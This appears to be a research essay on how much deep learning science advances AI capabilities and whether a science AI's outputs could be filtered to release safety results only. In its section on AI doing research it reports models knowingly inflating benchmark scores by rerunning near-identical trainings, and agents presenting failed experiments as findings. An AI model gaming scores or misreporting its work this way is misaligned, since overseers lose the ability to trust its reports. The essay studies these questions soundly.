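The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extrapolated the LSTM curve by a factor of more than 100,000. The result depends on the difference between the two curves' exponents. If that difference were a quarter smaller or larger, and the curve still passed through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that the pattern might change at larger scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that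 the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the measured progress is more reliable than the numbers, because it held in every variation the team tried.

The estimate of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction is probably too high. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which at the 2023 budget would have meant training a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. GPT-3 had already used 300 billion tokens. The calculation also uses Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, it gives about 2.4.

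### How much came from understanding

Most of the total gain did not come from research into why training works. The inventors of the Transformer were trying to build a better translation system, and the Chinchilla correction came from measurement. Of the remaining factor of 2.6, mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of 2 by the outside estimate, which leaves about 1.3 for normalization, position encodings and similar changes.

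That 1.3 is about 4% of the logarithmic total. It is the most that could be credited to theory, and the true share is smaller because several groups were already normalizing before the block when Xiong and colleagues explained why it helped. Counting careful measurement as deep learning science would add the Chinchilla correction and bring the 4% to about a fifth.

This accounting omits some of theory's benefits. It leaves out muP because the team tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. It also measures only compute, and Gundlach and colleagues note that normalization and learning-rate schedules help stability more than their small compute gains suggest. If large networks had kept breaking down during training, nobody could have obtained the Transformer's 352-fold gain. Theory that keeps large runs stable may therefore have been worth more than its 4%, though it's hard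 to say how much more.

Better data may matter more than any of this. In experiments published in September 2026, researchers combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset produced a gain of 12, while the newest recipe produced a gain of 3.7. These experiments were small too, and careful filtering may help large models less.

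### Converting gains into months

A gain of 22,000 in 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year. If methods improve by a factor r each year, a gain of g is worth

months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

For the 1.32 speed-up that Apple's researchers got from tuning each type of component separately, this gives just under four months. The table repeats the calculation for other gains and for two other trends, the 2.1-fold a year implied by Gundlach's total and the 10-fold a year that is Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress:

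| Gain | Size | Months at 2.1 a year | Months at 2.5 a year | Months at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompleteP's depth rule | 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate settings for each component | 1.32 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Correcting Gopher's size | 2.0 | 11 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Chinchilla correction, by Gundlach's estimate | 3.7 | 21 | 17 | 7 |
| Transformer, by Gundlach's estimate | 352 | 95 | 77 | 31 |

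These figures are upper bounds on the counterfactual gain, provided the gain stays the same size and leads to nothing else. They equal the counterfactual gain only if nobody else would have found the method, it works as well in a large model as in the experiment, and it doesn't overlap with anything developers already use. The second condition is doubtful for Apple's speed-up, which shrank as the model grew.

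The figures also cover only progress in methods. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the same period, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew about tenfold a year. Without the 1.32-fold gain, a developer would have reached the same effective compute only about six weeks later.

### Why the trend is disputed

Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and the error bars span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's own 80% interval is 2-fold to 50-fold. Researchers have to infer the trend from models that companies have released, often without knowing how much compute went into them.

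The 22,000-fold estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. One of the researchers who made the estimate, writing for Epoch AI, calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. The researcher also questions whether tenfold a year can be right. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs aren't that different. Better data may explain much of the difference in efficiency.

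If gains grow with compute, the trend also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They calculate that these models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Measured against LSTMs, progress could therefore look rapid for years even if nobody invented anything new. The same research suggests that, for a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

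The trend may have changed in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forum user, gw (2026), offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. gw argues that this should be the default explanation, without claiming that it is certainly right. Either way, the loss curve reflects both better methods and more compute, so it can't show how much the methods improved.

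The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

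The faster methods improve overall, the fewer months of progress any single finding represents. If methods now improve twice as fast as the 2.5-fold trend (6.25-fold a year), a 1.32-fold gain represents less than two months of progress.

### Who else would have found it

The case studies contain several parallel discoveries. Two groups showed at about the same time that Transformers can train without warmup if they normalize before each block. Two groups explained Kaplan's error in 2024. Without Hoffmann's correction, someone else would probably have found the error soon, because training budgets had nearly reached the point at which Kaplan's rule contradicted itself.

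Researchers can also often find an empirical substitute. Gundlach and colleagues needed good learning rates for networks of many sizes. Instead of using muP, they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a curve. muP is still the best candidate for a theoretical result with a sizable counterfactual gain, though the size of that gain is unknown. Yang and Hu had the rules before anyone is known to have worked out a full set by experiment.

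In an online discussion about spillovers, a researcher known for early work on human feedback guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, a 1% speedup would bring a given level of capability forward by a little over a month.

The guess assumes that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on compute. It also assumes that safety researchers contribute less than a third as much to capabilities as people who work on them directly. The researcher called the argument rough and said people should look at the facts of each case.

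The second assumption holds less well for deep learning science than for most safety work, since many theorists want to make training cheaper. If they contribute as much to capabilities as capability researchers do, the estimate for a field of that size rises to 3%, or between three and four months over ten years.

Another participant objected that people worried about AI safety have produced some unusually valuable ideas, such as human feedback and possibly H3. The researcher replied that most of these ideas had turned out to be irrelevant to progress. Where safety-minded people had plausibly sped up progress, as with OpenAI's training of GPT-3, they had done so on purpose by spending money on scale, so on this view GPT-3 wasn't a spillover.

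### One large gain

An average like 1% could still come from a very uneven distribution. In Gundlach's accounting, one innovation produced 72% of the total gain, while most of the others each produced less than a 1.5-fold gain. At a rate of 2.5-fold a year, the Transformer is equivalent to 77 months of progress and the Apple speed-up to less than four. A research program with a one-in-twenty chance of finding a gain as large as the Transformer's would therefore yield about as many expected months of progress as one certain to find a 1.32-fold gain.

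A record of small gains can't rule out a small chance that any given finding will be enormous. Suppose that chance were 10%. Twenty findings in a row would still all be minor about one time in eight. It would take about sixty minor findings in a row to make a 5% chance look unlikely, and the four cases don't contain sixty independent findings.

People may also fail to recognize a large gain when they find it in a small experiment. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold in Gundlach's smallest comparison, but the team estimates that it was 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

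Deep learning science produced no gain close to the Transformer's between 2012 and 2023, although many people were studying how networks train. The Transformer, the one gain of that size, came from people looking for a better architecture. So a one-in-twenty chance of such a gain seems high for a typical theory project, but perhaps not for a program that searches for new architectures on synthetic tasks, like the one that produced H3.

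### When AI does the research

A science AI could run far more experiments than the people in the case studies did. The best evidence on what current AI systems can do in this kind of research comes from general-purpose models trained on human text. A science AI would be trained on less information about the world, so the general-purpose models' results only suggest what it could do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether models can invent a training method. The target was SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each was asked to beat a strong baseline with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%.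 Fable's method didn't help.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance, and the transcripts show that both had recognized this would raise their scores. Two newer models still didn't fully solve the task, even though the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, and note that models are improving exceptionally fast.

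Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the usage budget unspent. This is thin evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them, although a second model made nearly all the same mistakes.

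AI systems do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks on which agents have beaten expert humans, including making small GPT-2-like models train faster. Prime Intellect ran 153 such attempts with 18 models for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, using a public contest to find better optimizers, with some attempts lasting eight days. Muon had its first success in the same family of contests. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from these contests scale to real training runs. Agents are still far from reliably surpassing human experts on a separate set of 140 tasks that require inventing methods that generalize.

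This pattern makes it less likely that a science AI would produce mostly understanding. Current systems are good at searching for a lower loss or a faster run, which is how people found most of the past gains. They are weak at choosing a question, noticing that the evidence is insufficient and starting again, which a good explanation of generalization would require. Synthetic tasks can be scored automatically, so a science AI might produce faster optimizers well before a theory useful for checking models. Newer models may already be closing this gap.

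Automation also affects whether a gain would have come anyway. If every large company has agents searching for better methods, someone else will soon find most results. A finding that would have given the field a six-month head start might give it only three months if research runs twice as fast. But a larger search is also more likely to find something rare. If one design in a thousand is a very large improvement, a team that tries twenty has a 2% chance of finding one, and an AI that tries a thousand has a 63% chance.

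The need to test at scale may limit this. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a science AI working on small networks would miss many of them, and its operators would need a lot of compute to find out which ones they had. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this slows AI improving its own software without more hardware, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. At the historical rate, compute grows by about 40% in three months, which would raise the gain from an older method like the Transformer by only about 10%. Most of the progress a company measures in that time would therefore have to come from new methods.

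## Whether a science AI's results could be filtered

Suppose a science AI found faster optimizers before it found much that helps people check AI systems. Its operator might want to publish the results that help safety and hold back the rest. That would work only if four things were true:

1. Results differ in how much safety value they offer for a given capability gain.
2. Someone can tell which results are which before releasing them.
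3. The safe part of a result keeps its value after the operator removes the rest.
4. The people who receive the safe part can't rebuild the rest.

All four conditions must hold for filtering to work. If every result helped safety and capabilities in the same proportion, the operator would have no basis for sorting them. If readers could work out the withheld part of a result, publishing the rest would reveal all of it.

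### How results differ

Nate Soares gave two examples in *2018 update our new research directions*, a strategy document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first is interval arithmetic, in which a program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, the program calculates that its square root lies between 2 and 3. Someone who discovers interval arithmetic can guarantee limits on the error in a calculation, but can't do the calculation any faster.

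The second example, probability theory, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't identify a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought MIRI should spread results like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but was much less sure about results like probability theory.

Deep learning science produces both kinds of result. Nanda and colleagues showed that a network adds using five frequencies. Their result describes one network after training, so it is close to interval arithmetic. muP is at the other extreme, because people use it to set up the next training run. The first premise is therefore probably true.

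A good ratio of safety value to capability gain may not be enough. In a toy example from another online discussion, powerful AI is 26 years away, and safety needs 25 years of research in which each step depends on the last, plus 900 researcher-years of work that many people can do at once. A result that completes all 900 researcher-years but brings powerful AI two years closer would leave only 24 years for the research that needs 25. The example matters less to someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, since there would be no time for 25 years of successive steps anyway.

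### Five filters and four results

An operator could filter results in at least five ways. It could allow only certain questions. It could restrict the form of the answers, for example to yes or no. It could measure how each result affects training and hold back those that make training cheaper. It could share results only with chosen recipients, or wait before publishing.

The table shows these filters applied to Hoffmann's scaling-law fit, the muP rule, Xiong and colleagues' analysis of normalization in Transformers, and restricted loss, a measure of a network's hidden progress during grokking.

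| Filter | Scaling-law fit | muP rule | Normalization analysis | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Fails: forecasting a model and dividing its budget take the same formula | Fails: explaining why two sizes behave differently leads to the rule | Fails: explaining why training breaks down suggests how to prevent it | Works for questions about finished networks |
| Form of answer | One forecast reveals little, but five can reveal the formula | Ten yes-or-no answers can reveal the rule | A bare warning that a run will fail still saves the run | A bare alarm helps safety teams, but also developers who compare runs |
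| Measured effect | A small test misses most of the gain | A test at one width shows no gain | Catches the gain if someone thinks to remove warmup | Misses the gain, because the measure doesn't change training |
| Recipient | One sentence can leak it | One short table can leak it | Helps little, since others already used the design | Works if the recipients train no large models |
| Delay | Buys little, since the old rule was about to fail visibly | May buy the most time | Buys little, since another group found the same thing by experiment | Unknown |

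### Filtering by question

An operator might allow only questions with a safety purpose, but these often lead to training that takes less compute. For example, a safety team that asks why a small model and a large one behave differently needs muP to rule out badly scaled learning rates. With Adam, muP leaves the input layer's learning rate alone and divides the other rates by the width. Releasing this one-sentence rule would release most of the gain, but withholding it would leave the safety team unable to compare the two models fairly, so the third premise fails.

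Banning such questions also has a drawback. MIRI found that its researchers held back from ideas that might help capabilities, and Soares thought these might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. The researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. A science AI presumably wouldn't be nervous, but the people who write its list of permitted questions would have the same problem, because a list narrow enough to be safe may leave out the questions most worth asking.

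### Yes-or-no answers

The operator could instead allow any question and restrict the answers. But answers that look harmless one at a time, such as forecasts of a model's loss, can reveal more together. By the refitted scaling law, a model like Gopher should reach a loss of 2.00 and one like Chinchilla a loss of 1.98. Together, the forecasts show that a model a quarter of the size does better for about the same compute. The formula has five constants, so five accurate forecasts for well-chosen model sizes and amounts of data are generally enough to work them all out.

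Even a single bit per answer can be too much. Suppose the AI only predicts which of two proposed runs will end with the lower loss. A developer lists 1,024 learning rates from smallest to largest. The loss usually falls as the rate approaches the best value and rises after it, so comparing the 512th rate with the 513th shows which half of the list contains the best one. The next answer halves the list again:

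1,024 → 512 → 256 → … → 2 → 1

A system that only predicts which of two training runs will do better can be used to tune settings. If 1,024 settings are in order, ten predictions single out one of them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The same search would otherwise take nearly 20 training runs. If the 1,024 candidates are combinations of settings in no particular order, the developer needs 1,023 predictions, which is still worthwhile if each prediction takes much less compute than a run.

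The muP rule contains even less information than that. For Adam, it sets a starting size and a learning rate for each of three kinds of layer, which makes six entries. Each entry is either constant or proportional to 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the width. That makes 3⁶ = 729 possible rules, so a developer who knew this much could find the right one with ten yes-or-no answers. The developer could also test the candidates on small networks without the AI. Knowing that such a rule exists may be enough for someone to rebuild it, which is a serious problem for the fourth premise.

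The operator could limit the number of answers, since three answers would narrow 1,024 settings only to 128. But the operator would also have to stop users from pooling answers, and a safety team monitoring a long run needs many answers too.

### Verdicts and proofs about finished networks

Restricting the AI to questions about networks that are already trained would avoid much of this. A developer would then have to pay for a training run before asking about it, and would already know the loss by then. A safety team could still learn things the loss doesn't show, such as whether the network memorized its examples or learned the rule behind them.

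The AI could also supply proofs. If a unit computes h = 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then h must lie between −1 and 2. The AI could carry such bounds from layer to layer to prove that a network's output stays below some limit for every input in a given range. Anyone could check the proof with simple arithmetic, and it wouldn't help a developer train the next network.

This seems to be the most promising kind of filter, but the bounds tend to loosen with each layer, so proofs of this kind are much harder for large networks. Some properties, such as honesty, also have no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove that a network has them, and an AI without data about people would be poorly placed to suggest a definition. Proofs about training are less safe to release than proofs about finished networks because they can reveal the training method. For example, stating Hayou's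 theorem about muP requires describing muP.

The restriction also gives up forecasts, including any warning before a model has a dangerous ability.

### Measuring safety and capabilities separately

An operator could judge results by their measured effects rather than their form. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend measuring how much any new safety method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on a standard image test. If only the safety metric improves, the method has clearly helped. If both improve, total risk could go up or down, because a more capable model can avoid some failures but also do more damage.

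Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it with almost no change in accuracy. This is good evidence that at least some safety gains come without capability gains.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study safety. They argue that many important safety problems don't require this, and that other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

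Their proposal has a clear advantage over arguing about each result in the abstract. In an online exchange, one participant said that the two kinds of progress can be separated by measurement but not by conceptual analysis, and asked for one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, whose designers took their test tasks from interpretability research but tested only fairly small language models.

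### How far the two go together

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and others, 2024) later tested how well existing safety benchmarks separate safety from capability. It combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguished the models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

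| Safety benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long passages, a task from research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
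| TAP | resists automated attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

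They also found it hard to predict a benchmark's correlation in advance. Two benchmarks can test almost the same thing and give opposite results. One example is calibration, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration error, adds a penalty for uncertainty:

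0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second

A lower Brier score is better, so the first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that doesn't penalize lower accuracy. An operator who used the Brier score to identify safety results would mostly release capability results.

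Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and the detection of hidden backdoors because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Deep learning science would probably contribute most to transparency, so the study has no numbers for the results that a science AI's operator would most want to release.

### Later replies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study authors' online summary, drew several objections from readers. One reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If weak and strong models' scores on a benchmark barely differ, nobody can use it to pass off a larger model as a safety advance, however high the correlation is. One author largely agreed.

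Another reader noted that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may partly reflect when companies built them. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. The same author replied that the correlations were a starting point and might not hold for later models or new safety techniques. One had already changed, as truthfulness scores had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models.

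Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that such correlations can be unstable. They ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behavior on one benchmark tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An operator who tested only a few networks could easily be wrong about whether there is a trade-off between safety and capability.

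The correlation with general knowledge also depended on the scoring formula. In the R-Judge benchmark, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

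Researchers also often omit the second measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 benchmarks scored only safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found serious weaknesses, and recommended that researchers map what they can't measure as well as what they can.

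### Measuring a finding's effect on training

A correlation across finished models doesn't show what a new finding would do. To learn that, the operator would have to train networks with and without the finding, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for new methods. This test is easy to run on an optimizer, but an explanation changes nothing until someone thinks of a use for it. Xiong and colleagues' analysis would have shown no gain until somebody tried training without warmup. Restricted loss doesn't affect the run it measures, so it would pass the test, even though a developer could use a version of it to stop unpromising runs early.

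The operator would also need to test at a large enough scale, because small tests can miss a gain. muP's settings match the standard ones at the width of the small model on which a developer tunes, so the gain measured there is exactly 1, meaning no improvement. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's recipes also differ much less at small compute budgets than at large ones.

Suppose a change has a gain of 1.05 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the gain stays the same at every scale, it is worth less than three weeks of progress at the historical rate of 2.5-fold a year. If it grows as fast as the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM, it reaches about 180 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A second test with ten times the compute would distinguish these two cases, because the gain would stay at 1.05 in one and reach 2.0 in the other. Slower growth is harder to detect:

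| Growth per tenfold rise in compute | Gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 7% | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| 91% | 1.05 | 2.0 | about 180 |

Random variation between small runs could easily hide the difference between 1.05 and 1.12. More compute would help, but the organizations with enough of it are mostly the large AI companies, so the operator might have to share a result with them to test whether doing so is safe.

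A filter based on small tests would also withhold some results that hardly matter at scale, because some gains shrink as models grow, as the one from Apple's separate settings did.

### Capability results are easier to check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, described a related problem in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they only have to check whether a number improved. In most sciences, they also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and whether an interpretation fits the data. This is harder, but scientists have a good record of doing it. In fields such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and often they never agree.

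A lot of capability research belongs in the first group, as does some safety research. But much safety research is ordinary science, and some is closer to philosophy. Mistakes in safety research may also be harder to recover from. A developer can try again after losing a training run to a supposed speed-up that doesn't work, but may not get a second chance after relying on a wrong safety argument.

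Sorting results by their ratio of safety value to capability gain can be hard, because a reviewer can measure the capability gain fairly well by training one network with the result and one without it, but may have to guess the safety value. A cautious operator might also release only confirmed results, which would favor results with a clear score, such as faster optimizers, over explanations of what a network learned.

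Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the middle group. Safety researchers can rerun a network, change its internals and test a prediction within hours, which biologists usually can't do. Their experiments also often need less compute than capability research. A science AI's work on small networks has the same advantages, so people could learn to judge its explanations well, though it would take them longer than reading a loss curve.

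### Choosing who receives the results

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about the misuse of AI.

MIRI thought it was very hard to predict which ideas an insight might lead to, and that keeping results internal would let it choose later what to release and to whom. It expected secrecy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce feedback from outsiders, and take work to maintain. Soares also noted that such secrecy matters less if powerful AI is close, because a deep theoretical insight then has little time to influence how people build it.

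The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI safety company, is more detailed. Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. Only named people could know about a secret project, while private information could be shared with particular groups. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capability progress had to start as secret. Private information could be made public only if every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

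The policy listed five kinds of information to treat as dangerous. One was a new theory that leads to faster training, which would cover much of deep learning science. Two others concerned published techniques, because people outside Conjecture might pay more attention to a technique if they knew the company was using it or interested in it. The 729 possible versions of muP show why such hints matter.

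Conjecture also calculated how quickly secrets get out. If each of 30 people keeps every secret with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them do is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% each, it falls to 4%. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. If a science AI produced 100 dangerous results and a reviewer had a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all would be 37%.

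Conjecture acknowledged that it is usually unclear in advance leaking which secrets would do serious harm. One reader complained that, apart from the five examples, the policy explained who would make each decision but not how. Both organizations therefore treated the second premise as doubtful, so they kept secret far more information than they expected to be dangerous.

Soares later proposed a network of trusted researchers, which would need practical rules. A commenter under *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* suggested nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted organizations and a forum off the public internet. Another commenter worried that if the researchers most concerned about safety stop publishing, the fastest progress may come from people outside the network who share everything and believe that more capable systems will align themselves.

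### The owner as a recipient

Another writer imagined a sealed laboratory whose researchers study how AI systems work. They can read everything others publish but release nothing themselves. If the lab keeps all its findings, no developer can use them to make AI safer. If it shares them with a few trusted AI companies, those companies may use them to build more capable models, and if it publishes them, anyone can. The writer conceded that a careful organization might avoid all three outcomes.

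The second outcome depends on who receives the results. A government testing body that trains no large models could use a measure of grokking to decide when to test a developer's system without making anyone's training cheaper, as long as the developer doesn't learn how the measure works.

A science AI's owner receives every result before any filter is applied. If the owner is a leading AI company, filtering publications keeps a faster optimizer from competitors, but the company still uses it in its own next model. The company may be under pressure to use it, since its staff can measure the savings in compute but can only estimate the risk.

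Google DeepMind already restricts what it publishes. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers today. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which cites the *Financial Times*, the company blocks some papers entirely, including ones that make its Gemini models look bad next to competitors. These rules protect Google's commercial position. They may slow other companies down, but Google can use the findings in the meantime.

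Filtering by recipient would work best if the science AI belonged to an organization that doesn't build leading models, such as a nonprofit or a government institute. It would have less reason to use the capability gains itself, but would probably also have less compute to find out which results become important at scale.

### Waiting before publishing

The benefit of a delay depends on when someone else would make the same discovery. If another group would find a result in T months and the operator waits D months before publishing, publication brings the result forward by T − D months, or not at all if D is larger than T. A six-month delay eliminates the head start if others would find the result in five months, but leaves 18 months of it if they would need two years. Short delays therefore work best on results that others would soon find anyway, where early publication speeds up progress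 least.

The safety benefit is always delayed by D months, unless the operator gives the result to safety researchers first. MIRI considered very long delays because it may take five or ten years to learn where an insight leads. But it also noted that waiting gives others less time to build on the work and makes duplication more likely. For an operator who expects powerful AI within a few years, a delay that long amounts to never publishing.

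### Whether small gains need a filter

Most of the gains in the case studies were small, so filtering might not be worth the trouble. Carlsmith doubts that safety researchers should restrict themselves much over capability gains. AI companies already spend enormous sums on capabilities, so safety researchers add comparatively little, and a meaningful safety benefit could easily outweigh what they add. By this argument, an operator who withholds a useful explanation to prevent a 1.1-fold gain is probably making a mistake, because that gain equals little more than a month of progress at the historical rate.

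The argument is strong for a single result but weaker for a science AI that keeps producing results. Twenty separate 5% gains would multiply to 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7, or about a year of progress at the historical rate. The true figure would be lower because such gains overlap.

Expecting a science AI to be useful is also in tension with expecting its capability gains to be negligible. A forum writer made a similar point about proposals to speed up progress on the particular AI skills that safety research needs. Supporters often say that this work is easy to advance because companies neglect it, but also that companies have already found all the easy capability gains. If the two kinds of work overlap, it's hard to believe both claims. Likewise, someone who thinks a science AI will explain much about training that human researchers have missed should also expect some of those explanations to make training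 cheaper.
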